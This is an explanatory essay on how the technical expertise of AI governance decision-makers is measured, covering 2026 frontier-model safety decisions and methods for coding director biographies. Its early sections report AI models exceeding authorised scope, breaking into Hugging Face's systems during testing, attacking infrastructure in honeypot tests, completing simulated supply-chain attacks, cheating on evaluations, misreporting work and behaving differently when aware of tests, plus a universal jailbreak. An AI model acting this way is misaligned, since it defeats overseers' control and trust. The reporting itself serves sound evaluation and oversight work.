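# Measuring the technical expertise of people who make AI governance and safety decisions

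## What do people who make AI safety decisions need to be able to judge?

A fairly small number of people decide whether the most capable AI systems are trained, released or kept on hold. They base these decisions on technical evidence, such as test scores, reports from specialists who tried to make a system misbehave, and estimates of how fast research is moving. Investors, journalists, regulators and academics want to know how much technical expertise these people have, meaning how accurately they can judge technical claims about AI systems, and some have tried to measure it. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so most attempts to measure it start from something visible, usually the career described in a published biography.

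Decision-makers are the people with formal power over a safety-relevant AI choice. A company's chief executive and senior managers start training runs and set launch dates. Its board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees risk, and some boards delegate safety questions to a small committee. Large developers also publish safety frameworks that state in advance what capabilities would oblige them to add safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A responsible executive or a group of senior staff at the company then decides whether a new model has reached one of these capability thresholds.

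Government officials have limited power over whether a company releases a particular model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before launch, but companies don't have to act on its findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticizes this arrangement. In six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a technique that defeats the model's refusals across all kinds of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and the decision to release remained OpenAI's.

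### Three decisions of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed a new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which it had never assigned before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Three weeks earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had said only that it could not rule the level out.

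Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on which a model writes attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data (contamination), so its staff built a second set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the host machine, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. Someone still had to judge whether these results met the threshold. Results on one browser and one operating system can't establish a claim about "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate on at least the first condition. It chose the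 more cautious answer, which seems right when a mistaken "yes" would mainly cause delay and inconvenience.

Four weeks later OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This time the evidence concerned the model's behaviour rather than any dangerous skills it might have. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not identify when it broke the story (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to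 do with safety and alignment. The decision therefore depended on judging how much worse was too much and whether a more capable product could make up for it, which no score can settle.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the technical document that developers publish alongside a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own tracking found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models. Anthropic's safety policy uses this doubling as a threshold because if AI speeds up the making of better AI, there is less time to catch problems. Anthropic's decision that it had not reached the threshold would still be correct if progress had doubled for a month and fallen back, doubled because the company bought more computing power, or risen by a factor of 1.8.

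The finding stood for seven weeks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions on 5 November. Its main finding was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a composite of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

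It is harder to say whether the September finding was wrong when Anthropic made it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The figure of 1.9 doesn't settle the question, because its interval straddles 2 and it covers acceleration from all causes. If AI accounted for two-thirds of the extra 0.9, simple addition would put the AI-attributable pace at 1.6 times the old one. The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi put it at about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models, and pointed out that the Opus 5.5 card already contained an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic's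 wording in September was defensible, but a board member who took it to mean that little was happening would have been wrong.

### The abilities these decisions call for

A person with a say in these decisions would have needed to be able to:

- read an evaluation report and compare what the testers measured with the wording of the threshold;
- ask what a negative result rules out and what it leaves open;
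- recognise when a model may behave differently under test than in use;
- notice how far a number depends on choices made by whoever calculated it;
- weigh evidence by who produced it, with what access, and who could edit or withhold it;
- choose a course before the evidence is complete, with an eye to which mistake would cost more.

It is easy to conclude too much from a negative result, as tests of GPT-6 Astra show. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during an evaluation in July, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But AISI, which also tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, found the opposite ordering for a different kind of misbehaviour. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI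 scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after explicit instructions that anything not listed was out of bounds. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's zero is evidence about only one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of setting. The strength of that evidence also depends on the number of runs. For example, no attempts in 100 independent runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%.

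AISI added that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation might have influenced some of its behaviour. This makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that suspects a test may behave better because it is being watched or worse because nothing is at stake. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report on an experiment with that model, which gives some direct evidence for the first effect. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, certain forms of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Decision-makers need to ask whether anyone has run such an experiment, even if they don't know how to run one themselves.

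The numbers also depend on choices that a summary can leave out. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating by the model. Results can also differ widely depending on what is measured. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company's measured progress had not quite doubled. Confusing individual output with the pace of a whole research programme would therefore produce an error of about a factor of six. Earlier in the year, the evidence was even thinner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discusses a determination that Anthropic based mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its automated evaluations had become too easy for its models.

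People who make safety decisions also need to be able to judge the terms on which outside evaluators get access. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing was consistent with its finding. METR (2026), which did some of that testing, had given the model five tasks over ten business days and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but the testing did not confirm the finding. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR had far more access for the November study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He defended the redactions by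 saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Kinds of expertise

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of specialist. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, which in AI safety means writing exploits, designing benchmarks or training models. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work competently with those who do it, but cannot do it themselves. Collins had in mind his own years among physicists who search for gravitational waves.

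Most of the abilities above are interactional. A director doesn't need to be able to attack a browser to ask whether Astra had seen the answers in training. The standard is still high. Collins and Evans thought that interactional expertise comes from long immersion in conversation with a field's specialists. They rated it well above what a person gets from reading technical papers alone, because someone who only reads cannot tell which papers the specialists take seriously. A board member who receives a system card a week before a meeting is probably in the same position.

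Contributory expertise is narrow. A machine-learning researcher who has trained large language models may never have looked for a flaw in an operating system, and would then be close to a layperson in judging the cyber evidence for Astra. The same researcher may have no experience of risk management, a separate skill that includes fixing the threshold before the results arrive, comparing the consequences of the two possible errors, and giving someone the authority to call a halt. Much machine-learning research is judged on average performance, which one disastrous action in ten thousand barely changes.

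A lawyer might do better on some items. Lawyers work out what a sentence commits its author to, so they would notice "sustained", "AI-attributable" and a developer's right to edit an evaluator's text. But the same lawyer may have no idea whether 20 browser flaws make a demanding test. These are possibilities about kinds of training, and individuals will differ a good deal.

Collins and Evans also described the skill of judging other people's expertise. They suggested that outsiders who lack the technical knowledge fall back on credentials, experience and track record. Decision-makers do this whenever they choose an adviser, and researchers who study decision-makers do it too, with less direct contact. How far advice can replace decision-makers' own understanding is a separate problem.

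### From a career record to a decision

A construct is the quality that a measure is supposed to capture, and a proxy is something observable that stands in for it. Suppose an employer wants to hire a skilled driver but has no time for road tests, so they ask how many years each applicant has held a licence. Driving skill is the construct and years with a licence are the proxy. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct. It is doubtful here, since some people get a licence and then hardly drive. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure predicts an outcome that matters, such as accidents. A measure can have one kind of validity without the other. For example, annual mileage may predict accidents quite well, because people who drive more have more chances to crash, but it would be a poor measure of skill.

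Degrees and job titles are the usual proxies for technical expertise in AI decision-makers, and the outcome of interest is the quality of their decisions. A career record suggests knowledge, knowledge supports judgement, and judgement contributes to a decision, so the link between proxy and outcome is indirect.

Credentials, knowledge, good judgement and influence over decisions don't always go together. A 2005 doctorate in computer vision is weak evidence that its holder understands evaluation awareness, and a self-taught engineer may understand it without any credentials. Knowledgeable people can also misjudge. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, though few people know the subject better. AISI's testers judged GPT-5.5's safeguards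 competently enough to break them but had no power over the model's release.

The correlation between a person's record and the quality of their decisions weakens with each stage of such a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation is 0.6 between record and knowledge, between knowledge and judgement, and between judgement and decision quality, and that each stage directly affects only the next. In a simple linear model, record and decision quality then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so even perfect information about people's records would account for only about 5% of the variation in how good their decisions are.

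To check the real figure, we would need to match people to decisions, which companies rarely make possible. For example, OpenAI used "we" when it announced Astra's Critical designation and didn't name anyone who had made that decision.

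## How do researchers code expertise from a biography?

Companies rarely reveal who made a safety decision, but they publish short biographies of their directors and senior managers. Researchers who want to compare thousands of people therefore code these biographies, which means labelling each person an expert or a non-expert according to a rule. They choose the people, collect the biographies, write a rule that defines expertise, apply it to each person, decide how many experts a board needs to count as an expert board, and check some of the labels.

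Two organisations have described in some detail how they code technology skills from biographies. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), a business-school group with corporate sponsors, matches biographies against word lists. MSCI, a company that sells stock indices and ratings to investors, has used language models. Both study large companies of every kind, and only a tiny share of these are AI developers.

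### Choosing the people and collecting the texts

*Enhancing AI Governance* (Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, 2026) covers all 14,528 people who sat on the boards of 1,120 companies between December 2021 and June 2025. The sample includes only companies that were in the MSCI World Index of large and mid-sized companies in developed markets for the whole period. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time, so their boards were not included.

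In MIT CISR's *Companies with a Digitally Savvy Top Management Team Perform Better*, Weill, Woerner and Shah (2020) studied executives. They downloaded biographies from a commercial database for 2,021 companies with revenues above $3 billion, then removed board members, investment bankers, administrative staff and people with catch-all labels such as "Other Key Executives", which left 16,841 biographies. A sample of directors or executives would not suit a study of AI safety decisions very well, because the person who judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold may be neither a director nor the head of a corporate function.

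US companies publish their directors' biographies in the proxy statement, a document that they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Since 2009, Regulation S-K has required them to disclose the experience, qualifications, attributes or skills that led the nominating committee to choose each director. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren used these disclosures to study how skills cluster on boards. The requirement gives researchers much more information, but every biography is also the company's own justification of an appointment.

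Tufford and colleagues (2026) couldn't find a biography for 3,028 directors, or 21% of their sample, and classified them all as non-experts. MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* (2024) left out people without a biography, but there were only 743 of them (3%). If Tufford and colleagues had done the same, their 286 AI experts would have made up 2.5% of the sample instead of 2.0%.

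Researchers also have to decide which version of a biography to use, because companies rewrite them. Tufford and colleagues coded each person's latest text and applied the result to the whole three and a half years. They wanted to avoid mistaking a change in wording after the launch of ChatGPT for a change in expertise. This seems sensible, but it means that a director who first worked on AI in 2024 counts as an expert in 2021. It also doesn't correct for any exaggeration in the latest text.

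### Keyword coding at MIT CISR

MIT CISR defines "digital savvy" as an understanding, gained through experience and education, of how emerging technologies will affect the success of businesses over the next decade. To measure it, the group's researchers searched the biographies of 40,000 directors for words that "signal exposure to digital ways of thinking and working", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, and also drew on surveys, interviews and company communications. Exposure is much weaker than understanding, because somebody can spend years near a technology without learning how it works.

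Weill and colleagues built the word list for their 2020 study of executives in several stages:

1. They started with descriptions of digitally savvy companies that executives had supplied at two MIT CISR events.
2. They read the biographies of 226 executives at nine large technology and manufacturing companies, whose boards the group had already classed as digitally savvy, and noted relevant education and work experience.
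3. They used software to find further terms in the biographies of 1,745 chief information officers and chief technology officers.
4. They divided the resulting 251 words and phrases into two sets, "digital awareness" and "enterprise expertise".

An executive counted as digitally savvy if the biography contained at least one term from each set. Digital awareness means knowing how digital technology can affect a business. In slides accompanying the study, Woerner (2020) describes the enterprise side as knowing, for example, when to commit to a new technology, when to experiment and when to find a partner.

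The two-set rule excludes people who know a technology but whose biographies show no sign that they have applied it in a large organisation. This may help explain why only 47% of chief technology officers qualified. Weill and colleagues thought too many of them had back-office jobs. The requirement makes sense for a study of corporate strategy, but it could work badly for AI safety. A researcher who has spent a career finding flaws in language models might fail because their biography contains no enterprise term, while a head of marketing could pass because of one digital project. Both cases are uncertain because the 2020 briefing doesn't list the terms.

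The list is also somewhat circular. Some of its vocabulary came from companies that had passed an earlier keyword test, so it probably favours people who describe themselves in the same style.

MIT CISR used a different list for its 2024 study of boards, which covered 28,779 directors of 2,788 US companies. In *Digitally Savvy Boards* (2025), Woerner and her co-authors say they chose 31 base words from the group's research and one author's experience as a director, then added variants of each word to reach a total of 162. The briefing gives AI, privacy technology and technology ethics as examples, but doesn't state how many of the words a director needed to qualify.

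The researchers needed new keywords because the old ones no longer distinguished between companies. When they applied the 275 terms from their 2019 board study to current biographies, the share of digitally savvy boards rose from 24% to 72%. The original study covered technologies such as social media, mobile, analytics and the cloud, as Relihan reported at the time in *The one thing missing from your board of directors*. Directors may have learned a great deal in five years, or the people who write biographies may have merely picked up the vocabulary. Keyword coding can't separate these explanations because both produce the same word count.

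A search for "AI" that accepts partial words also matches "retail" and "chair", and the second is a particular problem in studies of boards. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) avoided this by matching only whole words. It compared job titles and descriptions with a list of 213 terms, ignoring capitalization, and classed a job as AI-related if the text contained at least one term. Jobs without usable text counted as unrelated to AI.

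Whole-word matching can't distinguish between different meanings of the same word. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score job titles from 0 to 100 by how clearly they referred to AI work. The researchers told the model to ignore "first aid" and not to treat "business intelligence" as AI. They also told it that "data scientist" alone was not enough, which is a decision about who counts as an expert.

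Keyword coding takes little work, and anyone who uses the same list on the same biographies should get the same answer. But a keyword search will accept a director who "succeeded the founder of an AI company" and reject one who "led research on speech recognition", unless the second phrase is on the list. Neither MIT CISR briefing reports a comparison of its labels with a human reader's judgement.

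### Language-model coding at MSCI

A language model can take account of the sentence around a word, so researchers can give it a definition in place of a list. In 2024 MSCI used GPT-4 to sort 24,035 directors according to three definitions of AI expertise:

| Type | What it covers | MSCI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Developing and applying AI | Work in machine learning; an advanced degree in computational linguistics |
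| Transferable | A foundation for understanding AI | Work in data science; an advanced degree in mathematics |
| Ancillary | The risks and consequences of AI | Work in data privacy; an advanced degree in intellectual property law |

These categories match the abilities safety decisions require better than a single label does, since a privacy lawyer and a machine-learning engineer would notice different problems in the same report. They are still generous, because on MSCI's examples a mathematician who studied topology in the 1980s and has never used a computer for research would have transferable expertise. MSCI made the prompts available only to its clients, so other readers can't see exactly how it told the model to define each category. It compared the results with keyword searches and a manual review of 254 profiles, and reported 93% accuracy for direct expertise and 84% for each of the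 other types.

When Tufford and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-5, they replaced the three types with one, and they published their prompts. They defined the subject as artificial intelligence, including machine learning, large language models, natural language processing and computational linguistics. The model had to assess professional experience and education separately and give reasons for each answer. Evidence of either could be enough to classify someone as an expert.

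The prompt gives examples of professional experience that qualifies: hands-on work, a senior role directly related to AI, leadership of an organisation closely related to it, policy or regulatory oversight, and directing investments in it. On the academic side it accepts master's degrees, doctorates and "executive-level professional certifications" that explicitly address the subject. Three things are not enough on their own:

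- service on a board, even the board of an AI company;
- a bachelor's degree, even in AI;
- a statement that someone is an AI expert, if nothing in their background credibly supports it.

Excluding board service makes sense because otherwise a person with no relevant background could join the board of an AI company and then count as an expert on every other board they joined. But the rule also excludes a director who has learned a lot from ten years of questioning an AI company's scientists. The rule on bachelor's degrees does less harm, because an engineer who went straight from university into machine learning can still qualify through hands-on work.

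The list of qualifying experience is much more permissive. Under this rule, an executive certificate that may take a few weeks counts the same as a doctorate. A biography will also usually describe an investor the same way whether they picked up interactional expertise from years of conversation with founders or approved deals on the advice of colleagues who understood the technology.

MSCI's researchers used a stricter rule to identify climate expertise in *Who's the Climate Expert on Board?* (2024). They listed six kinds of experience that count, such as an academic post in a climate-related field or an executive role that requires technical climate knowledge, and ignored general phrases such as "climate expertise". This rule leaves less room for interpretation than "closely related", which GPT-5 has to interpret. For example, the 2026 prompt doesn't specify whether the head of a company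 that builds data centres leads an organisation closely related to AI.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Tufford and colleagues ran GPT-5 three times on each biography and took the majority verdict. If each run were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, at least two runs would be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of cases. In practice the errors won't be independent, since the model, the prompt and the biography are the same every time. Voting reduces random errors, but if GPT-5 consistently misreads a certain kind of job title, all three votes will be wrong.

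### Human coding and Cohen's kappa

Some researchers still read the documents themselves. For *Specialist Directors* (2024), the legal scholars Roy Shapira and Yaron Nili collected and coded data by hand from the proxy statements of companies in the S&P 500 and S&P 600, US indices of large and small companies. A human reader can work out that a laboratory did AI research even if the biography doesn't say so. But coding by hand is expensive, and the results are inconsistent because people get tired and interpret the same instructions differently.

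Researchers usually deal with the inconsistency by writing down the rules, having two people code the same sample independently, and measuring how far they agree. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when experts are rare. Two coders who each labelled 5% of people as experts purely at random would still agree about 90% of the time, almost always on non-experts. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that corrects for this:

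κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Anna and Ben each read 100 biographies. They agree that 6 people are experts and that 88 are not, so p_o is 0.94. Anna labels another 4 people experts, and Ben labels a different 2, so Anna calls 10% of the group experts and Ben calls 8%. By chance, they would agree on an expert in 0.10 × 0.08 of cases and on a non-expert in 0.90 × 0.92, which makes p_e 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. If they had each called half the group experts and still agreed on 94 people, kappa would have been 0.88.

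A common rule of thumb treats values between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, although the cut-offs are arbitrary. In this example, the two coders agree on 6 of the 12 people whom at least one coder considers an expert, so a study of those experts would look quite different depending on who did the coding.

Kappa measures reliability, but a reliable measure can be wrong. If Anna and Ben both believed that every data analyst was an AI expert, they might agree perfectly. The same limit applies when researchers compare a model with people. Tufford and colleagues had analysts review 254 randomly selected biographies and estimated that GPT-5 was 97% accurate against the analysts' judgments (they gave no kappa). Because the analysts used the same criteria as the model, the review tested whether GPT-5 applies MSCI's rule much as a person would, but it couldn't show whether people who satisfy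 the rule understand AI.

Researchers can also use human coding to train software. Harrison, Josefy and colleagues (2023) had people code a fairly small set of proxy statements for features of board leadership, then trained a machine-learning model on their decisions and produced a dataset of 22,388 observations. The model learns the rule from the coded examples, so researchers don't have to write a word list or a prompt, but it will also reproduce any errors the coders made consistently.

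### Skills matrices

Companies also publish their own assessments of directors' skills in skills matrices. A skills matrix is a table in the proxy statement, usually with directors along one side and skills along the other, and a mark wherever the company considers that a director has the skill. According to *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Governance Disclosure* (2025), the Council of Institutional Investors, a US investor association, highlighted matrices as best practice in 2014, and New York City's pension fund asked companies for them in 2017.

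The company decides which skills to list and how much experience earns a mark. It often starts by asking directors to assess themselves, and then the nominating committee and the company's lawyers settle the final version. The headings tend to be broad. IBM's 2025 matrix, as described by Tufford and colleagues, included "Innovation and Emerging Technologies". One of IBM's directors, Martha Pollack, is a computer scientist who edited the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. A mark under that heading could describe her or someone who once oversaw the launch of a mobile app.

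Outside organisations sometimes sort directors into categories of their own. In *Assessing Skills and Experience on US Boards*, Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, shows how it does this for the 200 largest US companies. Its categories include "cybersecurity/IT", "technology" and "technical/engineering". These categories make companies easier to compare, but any of them might contain an AI researcher or somebody who has never worked with AI.

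A matrix has one advantage over the other methods, because the company knows its directors and may credit them for knowledge that a three-sentence biography leaves out. Outsiders can't tell when this has happened, because the marks come without supporting evidence.

### From one director to a whole board

Researchers who compare companies need to turn their judgments of individual directors into a judgment of the whole board. MSCI counts a board as having AI expertise if it has at least one expert. MIT CISR requires three digitally savvy directors. If one director in ten met a given standard and these experts were spread at random over boards of ten, about 65% of boards would have at least one expert, but only 7% would have three or more.

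MIT CISR set its threshold at three savvy directors partly because, in its 2019 study, companies with one or two did not perform better financially than the rest. A board chair gave the researchers a plausible explanation: "When we had two, they talked mostly to each other". But because the researchers used performance to help choose the threshold, it is less surprising that boards meeting it perform better.

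Tufford and colleagues also tested whether a board has "integrated" its expert. At least one AI expert must be independent of management and of other interests such as a controlling shareholder, serve on fewer than four boards, and either own $150,000 of the company's shares or be subject to a share-ownership policy. That expert must also be chair, vice chair or lead director, or belong to a committee that oversees audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk. The list omits technology committees, so an AI expert whose only board role is on one would fail unless that committee also oversaw risk, even though the board may discuss AI there.

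### One biography under every rule

Suppose a company publishes this biography of an invented director:

> Helen Marsh joined the board in 2021. She is a partner at an investment firm, where she directs its investments in AI companies. She is also a non-executive director of an AI software company. She was previously chief privacy officer of an insurer, where she helped lead a digital transformation. She has a bachelor's degree in computer science, a law degree and an executive certificate in AI governance.

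Some of the verdicts below are guesses, because MIT CISR's briefings don't contain the full word lists and MSCI's 2024 prompts are not public.

| Rule | What matters in the biography | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MIT CISR 2020, 251 terms | "Digital transformation", plus a term for enterprise experience | Probably digitally savvy |
| MIT CISR 2024, 162 words | "AI" | Probably digitally and AI savvy |
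| 213-term list for jobs | "Artificial intelligence" in the description of her current job | Job is AI-related |
| MSCI 2024, direct | No work on developing or applying AI | Probably not an expert |
| MSCI 2024, transferable | Computer science, but only a bachelor's degree | Probably not an expert |
| MSCI 2024, ancillary | Chief privacy officer | Expert |
| MSCI 2026 | Directing AI investments; executive certificate | Expert |
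| Human coders who require hands-on technical work | Nothing | Not an expert |
| Skills matrix | Whatever the company considers sufficient | Probably a mark under "technology" |

Human coders given a vaguer instruction, such as "significant experience with AI", might well disagree about Marsh. One could count choosing AI companies as experience with AI, and another as experience with finance. Borderline cases like hers lower kappa and are probably common on boards.

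Small edits to Marsh's biography would change some verdicts but not others. If the company deleted the investment role and the certificate, she would no longer be an expert under MSCI's 2026 rule, which doesn't count her seat on the AI company's board or her bachelor's degree. She would probably still match the 162-word list, because "AI" would remain in the description of that board seat. If the company instead changed "digital transformation" to "AI-driven transformation", GPT-4 might code her as having direct expertise, although her career would be the same.

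If Marsh is the only director with any such background, her board has AI expertise by MSCI's standard but not by MIT CISR's. Suppose she is independent, owns enough shares and sits on no other board except the AI software company's, but her only committee here is the technology committee, which has no responsibility for risk. MSCI would then class her as an expert whom the board has failed to integrate, but would count her as integrated if she moved to the pay committee.

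## How many AI experts sit on boards, and how reliable are the counts?

The Conference Board, a business research group, reports in *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors have AI expertise. Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 68% of S&P 500 companies have at least one director with AI skills. The two figures describe the same large US companies about six months apart. Some of the difference arises because the first figure counts directors and the second counts boards, and a board of eleven needs only one expert to be counted. But Morgan Stanley also reports that 17% of directors have AI skills, which is about six times the Conference Board's figure.

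### What each study counted

ISS-Corporate, which sells governance services to companies, searched the proxy statements of S&P 500 companies for AI skills. *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* (Nikitas) reported that 13% of the companies had a director who met the study's own definition of an AI expert. A director could qualify by having any of these: a past or present job at a company in AI "or relevant industry", a seat on the board of such a company, a position relevant to the AI industry, a certificate in AI, or a job title related to AI. Because any job at an AI company counts, a former head of human resources at one would qualify.

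The 13% figure comes from proxy statements filed between September 2022 and September 2023. Rizak and Lomax (2025), in *AI in Focus in 2025*, used the same definition and found 20% for 2024. Suljanovic (2026), in *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability*, cites ISS-Corporate's finding that 69% of companies had no director with clearly disclosed AI skills in 2025, which means 31% had at least one. Hawkins (2026), in *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, still quoted 13% in April 2026 as the finding of a "recent report", a year after Rizak and Lomax had published their higher figure.

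The accounting firm EY (2026) counts directors whose AI experience is mentioned in the company's proxy statement. In EY's 2025 review of the Fortune 100, that experience ranged from a certificate in AI ethics to running a company with AI growth initiatives (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025). By the second standard, nearly every chief executive of a large company will soon count as having AI experience.

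ISS advises shareholders on how to vote and belongs to the same group as ISS-Corporate. It records directors' skills from company disclosures. Its *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) gives a count for 3,048 US companies, most of them much smaller than those in the S&P 500. Morgan Stanley used a later ISS dataset that covers only non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't help run the company. In that dataset, the AI label means prior experience in AI, machine learning "or a related topic".

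MSCI and MIT CISR use the coding rules described in the previous section. MSCI gave an earlier count in a podcast, *There's AI in My Boardroom* (2023), without explaining how it had searched the biographies.

| Source | Date of data | Group | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI (podcast) | August 2023 | About 24,000 directors worldwide | 0.5% of directors, 5% of companies | Any AI-related expertise in the biography |
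| Nikitas | September 2022 to September 2023 | S&P 500 | 13% of companies | Job, board seat, certificate or title related to AI |
| Rizak and Lomax | 2024 | S&P 500 | 20% of companies | The same |
| Woerner and co-authors (MIT CISR) | 2024 | 2,788 US companies with revenue above $1 billion | 26% of boards have three or more | Words in the biography |
| Tufford and colleagues (MSCI) | Mid-2025 | 1,120 companies in developed markets | 2% of directors, 25% of companies | Professional or academic experience, as judged by GPT-5 |
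| Suljanovic | 2025 | S&P 500 | 31% of companies | Clearly disclosed AI skills |
| The Conference Board | December 2025 | S&P 500 | 2.7% of directors | No definition in the announcement |
| ISS | January 2026 | 3,048 US companies | 16% of companies | Specialised AI skills |
| EY | 2026 | S&P 500 | 5% of directors, 37% of companies | AI experience mentioned in the proxy statement |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | Non-executive directors, S&P 500 | 17% of directors, 68% of companies | Experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic |

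MSCI's 2% covers everyone who sat on one of the boards at any time in three and a half years, while the 25% describes boards in June 2025. The share of boards with an expert rose from 15% to 25% over the period, so experts probably made up closer to 2.6% of directors in office at the end.

### Converting directors into boards

Suppose that a share p of all directors are experts, and that chance alone decides which boards they join. The share of boards with at least one expert is then

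1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of seats. S&P 500 boards typically have 10 to 12 directors, according to The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). With eleven seats and 2.7% of directors, the formula gives 1 − 0.973¹¹, or about 26% of boards. So "under 3%" and "about a quarter" can describe the same amount of expertise, and a writer who wants to alarm or reassure readers can pick whichever suits.

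The formula works well when experts are rare. EY's figures for 2022 were 1% of directors and 11% of companies, and the formula predicts 10.5% of companies. From the podcast's 0.5% of directors, it predicts about 5% of companies, which is what MSCI found. The formula's predictions are too high when more directors are counted as experts. From EY's 5% of directors in 2026, it predicts 43% of companies, but the actual figure is 37%. From Morgan Stanley's 17%, it predicts 84% of boards with ten non-executive seats, but the actual figure is 68%.

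The formula fails there because directors with the AI label cluster on the same boards. In Morgan Stanley's data, 9% of companies have six or more of them. If the label were distributed at random, fewer than one board in 300 would have that many. Clustering also distorts estimates of the share of directors from the share of boards. Given that 68% of boards had a director with AI skills, the formula would put the share of directors at about 11%, when it is actually 17%.

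MIT CISR's 26% is the share of boards with at least three qualifying directors, so it is not directly comparable with MSCI's 25%. If qualifying directors were spread randomly across boards of ten, about 18% of directors would have to qualify for 26% of boards to have at least three. MIT CISR therefore finds roughly seven times as many qualifying directors as MSCI, which makes sense because it looks for general digital knowledge as well as knowledge of AI.

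The S&P 500 counts can all be put in the same unit, with eleven seats assumed wherever a source gives only companies:

| Date of data | Source | Share of directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The Conference Board | 1.5% |
| 2022 | EY | 1% |
| 2022 | Rizak and Lomax | about 1.1% (converted from 11% of companies) |
| 2022–23 | Nikitas | about 1.3% (from 13%) |
| 2024 | Rizak and Lomax | about 2% (from 20%) |
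| 2025 | Suljanovic | about 3.3% (from 31%) |
| December 2025 | The Conference Board | 2.7% |
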